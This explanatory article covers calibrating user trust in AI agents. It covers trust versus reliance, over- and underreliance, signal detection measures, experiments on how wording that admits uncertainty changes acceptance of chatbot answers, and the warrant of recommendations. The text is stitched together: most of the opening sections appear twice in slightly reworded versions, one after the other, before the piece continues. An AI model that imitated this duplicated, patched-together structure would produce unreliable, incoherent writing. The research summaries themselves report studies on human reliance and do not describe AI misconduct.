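# Calibrating user trust in AI agents: stated uncertainty, recommendations and requests for input

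## Trust, reliance and what it means to calibrate them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, before reporting to its user. Trust calibration means matching the user's trust in the system, and reliance on it, to how dependable the system is in each case. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial control, where operators sometimes followed faulty automation and sometimes rejected automation that worked. It matters for agents because the user usually sees only a finished result and a short report, and has to decide from those whether to act. That decision depends partly on whether the agent states how unsure it is, recommends an option with reasons, asks for information it lacks, or gives only a conclusion.

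### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer has one piece of text to check, but an agent's result can depend on choices the user never sees. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order printer paper from the cheapest supplier. The agent has to decide which suppliers to search, whether to count delivery charges, what to do about a website that will not load, and whether slightly thinner paper counts as the same product. Any of these choices could change the supplier, but the agent reports only that it ordered from the one with the lowest price. To check this properly, the manager would have to redo most of the search, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The money has also been spent by then, whereas a user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may only need to ask again.

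Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models, suggests how far real use has moved in this direction. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which is somewhat reassuring, but someone still has to notice a mistake before undoing it. Claude itself classified the actions, and about half of the activity was software engineering,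 so the percentages may not hold for agents that book travel or draft contracts.

### Trust and reliance

The standard vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automated systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour. With an AI agent, it means accepting a result, acting on it, or handing over the task in the first place. Lee and See place the two at different points in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Other factors can intervene along the way, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to set it up or because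 doing so is more trouble than it saves.

People may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. For example, an agent fills in a shop owner's tax return, which is due at midnight. At eleven o'clock, the owner thinks several of the figures look doubtful but has no time to go through the receipts again. The owner files the return anyway, relying on the agent completely despite having little trust in it.

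Programmers seem to show a milder version of this. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which summarises the programming site's yearly survey, 80% of developers used AI tools and 29% trusted their accuracy. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports from the same survey that 47.1% used the tools daily, while 46% actively distrusted their accuracy. These figures show distrust alongside use, but not how much developers rely on the tools. A developer who distrusts a tool and reads every line it produces may be relying on it to the right degree.

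Overreliance is accepting outputs the user should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting outputs the user should have accepted. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the plane into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Underreliance of this kind is not newsworthy and is easy to overlook when discussing the danger of trusting AI too much.

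### Two kinds of calibration

Lee and See consider a person's trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add two properties that also matter for agents. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A user with high specificity might trust an agent to fix a spreadsheet formula but doubt it when it negotiates a price, and might also notice when changed circumstances have made it less dependable.

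People find it hard to keep their trust specific to each task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system's accuracy differed from task to task, but participants partly carried over their beliefs about it instead of sensibly starting afresh. A belief in its accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers recorded these beliefs separately from the choice to accept or ignore an output, and found that the choice mainly followed the belief. So trust does drive reliance, at least in a setting without deadline pressure. However, the outputs were scripted and each decision was a single yes or no, whereas supervising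 an agent can involve hours of continuous work.

Trust calibration, which is a property of the user, differs from what machine learning calls calibration, and confusing the two causes trouble. Model calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. If a model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers and eighty of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Model calibration can be measured without any users, because it depends only on the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

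An agent's stated confidence can be well calibrated without its user relying on it appropriately, and the reverse is also possible. If an agent's confidence figures are perfect but its user accepts everything without reading them, the user overrelies whenever the agent is wrong. Another agent might report every result as certain, but be used by an accountant who has learned from experience that it handles invoices well and foreign currency badly. If she accepts the invoices and redoes the currency conversions, her reliance is about right even though the agent's stated confidence is uninformative.

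A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those ratings which answers are wrong.

### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual experiment, participants do tasks for which the researchers know the right answers. The researchers show them a system's outputs and count how often they accept wrong ones and reject right ones. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of overreliance and only 8 reported one of underreliance. This imbalance could mislead, because a design that makes people accept fewer outputs, right or wrong, will look like a success if researchers count only the wrong answers people accept.

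Agreement with a system is also a poor measure of reliance because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, it does not separate people who relied on the system from people who had already reached the same judgement. Researchers can separate them by having participants answer alone, see the system's output, and then answer again, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the person switched is called relative AI reliance. Among cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer is called relative self-reliance.

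Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved. The formula for weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the advice, where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the advice outright. If a project manager guesses that a job will take 40 days, an agent's plan puts it at 60, and the manager settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. It measures the advice's influence, not its accuracy, so it would be 0.75 whether the job took 62 days or 42.

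Many experiments also ask participants how confident they feel or how much they trust the system. These ratings are easy to collect and measure trust as an attitude, but they are unreliable evidence of behaviour because, as Raees and Papangelis note, people can give high ratings to a system that merely tends to agree with them.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer trust from records of what users do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges between chatbots and their users. Where a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed it. The rest continued with no visible check, and the transcripts don't show whether those users believed the chatbot, didn't care, or checked elsewhere. Anthropic's data on Claude Code are also easy to misread. Newer users let the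 agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, which suggests that many had switched from approving every step to watching and intervening, rather than growing complacent.

It is uncertain how far these methods apply to agents. Asking users twice requires them to have an answer before seeing the agent's, and someone who delegates two hours of research usually has none. An agent's report may also contain nine sound findings and one bad one, in which case a sensible reader would neither accept nor reject the whole report.

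### Lowering trust and calibrating it

Making people trust a system less is an easy way to reduce overreliance, but it is different from calibrating their trust. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and its user accepts 90% of each kind. She accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

The designers now attach a warning to every answer, and her acceptance rate falls to 70%. She accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. That is four fewer wrong answers accepted than before, but she also rejects sixteen more right ones. One in five of the answers she accepts is still wrong.

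Suppose instead that the warning appears on only 25 answers, 15 of them wrong and 10 right. She accepts 40% of the answers with a warning and 90% of those without one. On average, she accepts 67 right answers and 10.5 wrong ones per batch.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, gives names to what changed. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Let z convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then

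d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first quantity, d′, measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones and is zero if she cannot tell them apart. The second, c, measures her general leaning and is negative if she tends to accept answers and positive if she tends to reject them.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | d′ | c |
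|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 20% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Warning on every answer | 56 | 14 | 20% | 0 | −0.52 |
| Warning on 25 answers | 67 | 10.5 | 14% | 0.92 | −0.52 |

Both warnings leave her with the same leaning, but only the targeted one gives her any ability to discriminate. Although the example is invented, the distinction matters for any experiment on wording that admits uncertainty, because a drop in acceptance could come from either column.

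Lowering trust is sometimes worthwhile anyway. The blanket warning leads users to reject sixteen right answers to avoid four wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, as is probably true for a drug dose. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, includes the stakes in its definition of calibrated trust. It defines overreliance as using a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as using one too strict.

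Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which examines how to measure the time AI saves, observes that even a well-calibrated worker would check little when the stakes are low. In the simplest case, if a check takes ten minutes and always finds the error, and a missed error wastes a hundred minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10%. A user who accepts an agent's choice of meeting room without checking it may therefore be well calibrated.

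Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting an AI's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. No one can do that without already knowing the answers. The definition also leads to contradictions. When people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet researchers who apply the definition find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and call it overreliance. Guo and colleagues propose comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and judges the probabilities correctly. They then divide the user's shortfall into the part due to relying too much or too little overall and the part due to relying in the wrong cases.

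The targeted warning illustrates this. Suppose the 100 answers are all yes or no, the user's own first answer was the opposite each time, accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, and the warning is her only clue. If she accepted everything, she would be right 80 times. The ideal user accepts the 75 answers without a warning, rejects the other 25, and is right 85 times. The actual user is right 76.5 times, which is worse than if she had accepted everything. If she had accepted the same number of answers but chosen them as well as the warnings allow, she would have been right 84.5 times. So of the 8.5-point gap between her and the ideal user, 0.5 points come from how many answers she accepted and 8 from which ones. Her caution would be better than accepting everything only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

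Real users can distinguish correct AI advice from wrong advice, but only slightly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When a person's first judgement differed from the AI's, the person adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Using the formulas above, those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which indicates weak discrimination, and a c of about +0.6, which indicates a marked preference for one's own first answer. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, these people lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice.

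These participants underrelied on advice, but users of agents may not. The participants had their own judgement to defend, and the advice was a single classification. Someone who has delegated a whole task has much less judgement of their own to weigh against the agent's, so I would guess that users of agents often overrely instead, though we cannot tell from these data.

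## Trust, reliance and what it means to calibrate them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, before it reports to its user. Trust calibration means matching the user's trust in such a system, and the user's reliance on it, to how dependable the system is in each case. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial control, where operators sometimes followed faulty automation and sometimes rejected automation that worked. It matters for agents because the user usually sees only a finished result and a short report, and must decide from these whether to act. The wording of the report can affect that decision. An agent can state how unsure it is, recommend an option with reasons, ask for information it lacks, or give only a conclusion.

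### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer has one piece of text to check, but an agent's result can depend on choices the user never sees. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of printer paper and place an order. The agent has to decide which suppliers to search, whether to count delivery charges, what to do about a website that will not load, and whether slightly thinner paper counts as the same product. Any of these choices could change which supplier it picks, but it reports only that it ordered from the one with the lowest price. To check the result properly, the manager would have to redo most of the search, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The agent has also already spent the money, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer might have required only a second question.

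Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models, gives some idea of how far real use has moved in this direction. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One likely reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but someone still has to notice a mistake before undoing it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions. About half of the activity was software engineering,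 so the percentages may not hold for agents that book travel or draft contracts.

### Trust and reliance

The standard vocabulary comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, which with an AI agent means handing over a task, accepting a result or acting on it. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes such as trust, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to actions such as reliance. Other factors can intervene between these steps, so "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to set it up, or because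 setting it up is more trouble than it saves.

People may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions). Suppose an agent has filled in a shop owner's tax return, which is due at midnight. The owner thinks several of the figures look doubtful, but it is eleven o'clock and there is no time to go through the receipts again. The owner files the return, relying on the agent completely despite having little trust in it.

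Programmers seem to show a milder version of this. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which summarises the programming site's yearly survey, 80% of developers used AI tools and 29% trusted their accuracy. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports from the same survey that 47.1% used the tools daily, while 46% actively distrusted their accuracy. These figures show that some developers use tools they distrust, which is weaker than showing that they rely on them. A developer who distrusts a tool and reads every line it produces may be relying on it exactly as much as they should.

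Overreliance is accepting outputs that the user should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting outputs that the user should have accepted. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers, which put much of the controllers' benefit at risk. This kind of failure doesn't make the news and is easy to overlook when discussing the danger of trusting AI too much.

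### Two kinds of calibration

Lee and See describe a person's trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add two properties that matter a good deal for agents, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. A user whose trust is highly specific might trust an agent to fix a spreadsheet formula but doubt its ability to negotiate a price, and might also notice when changed circumstances have made it less dependable.

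People find it hard to keep their trust specific to each task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants carried their beliefs about the system's accuracy from one task to the next, although its accuracy varied and they should have judged it afresh each time. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers recorded these beliefs separately from the choice to accept or ignore an output, and found that the choice mainly followed the belief. So trust does drive reliance, at least when no deadline interferes. The study used scripted outputs and single yes-or-no decisions, which differ greatly from supervising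 an agent through an afternoon's work.

The word "calibration" has another meaning in machine learning. Model calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. If a model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers and eighty of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Model calibration can be measured without any users, whereas trust calibration is a property of the user.

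An agent's stated confidence can be well calibrated when its user's reliance is not, and vice versa. If an agent's confidence figures are perfectly calibrated but its user accepts every result without reading them, the user overrelies whenever the agent is wrong. Now suppose an agent reports every result as certain, but its user, an accountant, has learned from experience that it handles invoices well and foreign currency badly. She accepts the invoices and redoes the currency conversions, so her reliance is about right even though the agent's stated confidence is worthless.

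A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers usually give participants tasks with known answers, show them a system's outputs, and count how often they accept wrong outputs (overreliance) and reject right ones (underreliance). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of overreliance and only 8 reported one of underreliance. This imbalance could mislead, because a design that makes people accept fewer outputs, right or wrong, will look like a success if researchers measure only overreliance.

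Simple agreement is also a poor measure because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, it does not separate people who relied on the system from people whose own judgement was the same. To tell them apart, researchers can have participants answer alone, see the system's output, and then answer again, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. They can then look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the system's output was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they started out wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they started out right and the system was wrong.

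Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved. The formula for weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. If a project manager guesses that a job will take 40 days, an agent's plan puts it at 60, and the manager settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. Zero would mean the manager didn't move, and 1 would mean the manager adopted the advice outright. The figure measures the advice's influence, not its accuracy, so it is 0.75 whether the job takes 62 days or 42.

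Many experiments also ask participants how confident they feel or how much they trust the system. These ratings are easy to collect and capture trust as an attitude, but they are unreliable evidence of behaviour, because people can give high ratings to a system that merely tends to agree with them.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer trust from what users do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges between chatbots and their users. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed it. The rest continued with no visible check. Those users may have believed the chatbot, not cared, or checked elsewhere, and a transcript can't show which. Anthropic's data on Claude Code are also easy to misread. Newer users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions,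 compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which suggests that many had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in, rather than growing complacent.

It is uncertain how many of these methods carry over to agents. Asking users for their answer before and after seeing the AI's advice requires them to have a first answer, and someone who delegates two hours of research usually has none. An agent's report may also contain nine sound findings and one bad one, in which case a sensible reader would neither accept nor reject the whole report.

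### Lowering trust and calibrating it

Making people trust a system less is an easy way to reduce overreliance, but it is different from calibrating their trust. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and its user accepts 90% of each kind, so she accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

The designers now attach a warning to every answer, and her acceptance rate falls to 70%. She accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. That is four fewer wrong answers accepted than before, but she also rejects sixteen more right ones. One in five of the answers she accepts is still wrong.

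Suppose instead that the warning appears on only 25 answers, 15 of them wrong and 10 right. She accepts 40% of the answers with a warning and 90% of the others. On average, she then accepts 67 right answers and 10.5 wrong ones per batch.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, gives names to what changed. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Let z convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then

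d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first quantity, d′, measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero if she cannot tell them apart. The second, c, measures her general leaning, and it is negative if she tends to accept answers and positive if she tends to reject them.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | d′ | c |
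|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 20% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Warning on every answer | 56 | 14 | 20% | 0 | −0.52 |
| Warning on 25 answers | 67 | 10.5 | 14% | 0.92 | −0.52 |

Both warnings leave her with the same leaning, but only the targeted one gives her any ability to discriminate. Although the example is invented, the distinction matters for any experiment on wording that admits uncertainty, because such wording could lower acceptance with or without raising d′.

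Lower trust is sometimes still worthwhile. The blanket warning makes users reject sixteen right answers to avoid accepting four wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one. That is probably true for a drug dose. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes calibrated trust depend on the stakes. It describes a person as overrelying when their bar for accepting an answer is too low for the harm a mistake would do, and as reflexively suspicious when the bar is too high.

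Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. In the simplest case, if a check takes ten minutes and always finds the error, and a missed error wastes a hundred minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which examines how to measure the time AI saves, observes that even someone with well-calibrated trust would do little checking when not much is at stake. A user who accepts an agent's choice of meeting room without checking it may therefore be well calibrated.

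In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, because it leads to contradictions. When people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the definition find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and call it overreliance. Guo and colleagues propose comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and judges the probabilities correctly. They then divide the user's shortfall into the part due to relying too much or too little overall and the part due to relying in the wrong cases.

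In the targeted warning example, suppose the 100 answers are all yes or no, the user's own first answer was the opposite each time, accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, and the warning is her only clue. If she accepted every answer, she would be right 80 times. The ideal user accepts the 75 answers without a warning, rejects the other 25, and is right 85 times. The user in the example is right 76.5 times, fewer than if she had accepted everything. If she had accepted the same number of answers but chosen them as well as the warnings allow, she would have been right 84.5 times. So of the 8.5 answers separating her from the ideal user, only 0.5 is due to how many she accepted, and the other 8 are due to which ones she accepted. Her choices would be better than accepting everything only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right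 one.

Real users discriminate slightly between correct and wrong advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When a person's first judgement differed from the AI's, the person adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Using the formulas above, those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 (weak discrimination) and a c of about +0.6 (a marked preference for one's own first answer). The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so these people missed a good deal of useful advice.

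This result may not extend to users of agents. These participants had their own judgement to defend, and the advice was a single classification. Someone who has delegated the whole task has much less of their own judgement to defend, and may well overrely on the agent.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that someone, even if only the experimenter, knows which answers are right. But people often ask agents questions with no answer key, such as which of two candidates to interview, whether to lease or buy a van, or how to structure a report.

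Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust requires a judge of correctness, a fixed standard, and a settled list of goals and alternatives. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. It is unclear whether the hiker's trust was well calibrated. The tool was right about the distance, but nobody could have known which path would end without an injury. The hiker had also wondered whether to wait for the fog to clear, which the recommendation didn't address. Advice can also change what the user wants, and the standard then changes too. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but they think the framework of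 Guo and colleagues works only for those, because it takes the goals and payoffs as given.

That seems right about the hiker, though it leaves a user with a recommendation on the screen and a decision to make. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, offer something to go on. They ask over what range of circumstances a recommendation has support, and estimate this by putting varied versions of the question to the model. Take the advice to lease the van:

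- If the advice changes when the user simply asks again, or lists the two options in the other order, it has no warrant.
- If it survives that but flips once the user adds a plausible detail, such as a very high yearly mileage, its warrant is conditional.
- If it holds under every reasonable detail but fails in some related situation, such as a larger firm, its warrant is basic.
- If it holds there too, its warrant is strong.

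A model's stated confidence cannot serve this purpose, because it can be checked only against known answers and because a model may express high confidence and still reverse itself when asked the same question again. Vardi and Sedoc tested the scheme with seven models on 100 choices between two options. For all seven, independent human judges agreed more with recommendations that had stronger warrant, and the relationship was statistically significant for six.

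A stable recommendation can still be wrong. A model with a consistent bias towards leasing would pass all of these tests, and human judges may share the bias. The study also didn't involve agents. A question takes seconds to repeat, but repeating a forty-minute agent run several times may not be worthwhile for the decision at hand. The scheme does define "appropriate" reliance without needing known correct answers, as relying on a recommendation only as far as its support extends. In the van example, the user would find out that the advice depends on mileage and check the odometer before signing the lease.

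## How wording that admits uncertainty changes what users do

Stated uncertainty is any wording or figure in an output that tells the user how likely the output is to be wrong, or why. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has searched for the cheapest printer paper but has not yet placed the order. It could admit doubt to the office manager in at least five ways:

- First-person doubt: "I'm not sure, but Harlow seems to be the cheapest."
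- Impersonal doubt: "It's unclear, but Harlow seems to be the cheapest."
- A number: "Harlow is the cheapest (70% confident)."
- Doubt about one part: "Harlow has the lowest price per ream, but I could not confirm its delivery charge."
- A standing disclaimer: a line under every report warning that the agent can make mistakes.

The manager can tell what to check only from the doubt about the delivery charge. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in long chatbot answers, sorts ways of expressing uncertainty into numerical, graphical and verbal forms. The same doubt can appear as a percentage, a shaded word or a phrase.

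Researchers have tested several of these forms on chatbots, search answers and puzzle-solving models. None of the studies below had people judge the result of an agent's multi-step work, so applying their findings to agents requires inference.

### The "I'm not sure, but…" experiment

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Participants were split into four groups, and all could use any source. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose answers really came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four of these answers were right and four were wrong. One of the three groups saw the answers with no doubt added, another saw first-person doubt on half of them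 ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the third saw impersonal doubt on half of them ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so those answers were no more likely to be wrong than the confident ones. This isolates people's reaction to the wording, but it means the doubt couldn't help them decide which answers to reject.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Correct overall | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong | Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) |
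|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.95 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 3.66 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.80 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

The figures are estimates from statistical models, so the columns do not average exactly. First-person doubt lowered agreement by about 6 points, lowered confidence in the system's answers, and raised accuracy by about 9 points. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same directions, none of which was significant.

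First-person and impersonal expressions of doubt did not differ significantly from each other in their effects on agreement, confidence or accuracy, so the results don't show that doubt works only when the system says "I". The two wordings did differ in how willing people were to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 after first-person doubt, 3.36 after impersonal doubt and 3.25 with no doubt. One participant found the system "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. The difference may come from how participants explained the doubt. After first-person wording, 20.7% attributed it to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% after impersonal wording. People who saw the impersonal version more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

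People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, because they searched the web themselves on nearly every question and the system was wrong half the time. On questions the system got wrong, seeing its answers made people less accurate, but they regained a little under half of that loss when the system expressed doubt in the first person.

### Rejecting wrong answers or rejecting more of everything

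Higher accuracy could mean that the AI's stated uncertainty helped users tell right answers from wrong ones, or only that they accepted fewer of both, which does little harm to accuracy when half the answers are wrong. Measuring d′ (how well users tell right answers from wrong ones) and c (their general tendency to accept or reject answers) can distinguish these explanations.

For the table above, these measures suggest better discrimination. The group that saw no doubt had a d′ of about 0.8, the impersonal group about 1.0 and the first-person group about 1.2. The groups' general leaning differed much less, with a c of about −0.8 for the group that saw no doubt and about −0.7 for the other two.

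Within each group, however, people accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, when the answers expressed doubt. In the first-person group, they accepted 89% of right answers with doubt and about 92% without it. For wrong answers, the figures were 48% and 56%, so d′ was about 1.3 with or without doubt. In the impersonal group, doubt lowered acceptance of right answers from 94.8% to 83.1% and of wrong answers from 67.2% to 52.0%, and d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. Because doubt was assigned at random, it could hardly have lowered acceptance of wrong answers alone.

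The first-person group did better overall partly because of how it handled answers that expressed no doubt. When one of these answers was wrong, people in this group still got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. Seeing a few admissions of doubt may have made them more cautious for the whole session, but that is a guess, and Kim and colleagues describe their split between right and wrong answers as exploratory.

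Whether expressing doubt improves users' accuracy overall depends on how many of the doubtful answers are wrong. Impersonal doubt lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the answer was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the answer was wrong, so it helps overall only if more than about 43% of the doubtful answers are wrong. For first-person doubt, the break-even point is around 30%. If a system were right 80% of the time and expressed doubt at random, and people reacted as they did in this experiment, impersonal doubt would make them about 6 points less accurate on the doubtful answers, and first-person doubt about 1 point less accurate. A real system would do better to the extent that its doubt matched its errors. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) examines this match.

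A much larger experiment also found little sign of selectivity. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of correctness. In the wrong physics answer, for example, the chatbot multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and reported an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared rather than 2.

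On a five-point scale, participants who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, the same ratings they gave to right and wrong answers respectively. The indicator was arbitrary, yet it affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Low confidence lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Participants were rating a screenshot, and they might have tried harder if they had had to act on the answer.

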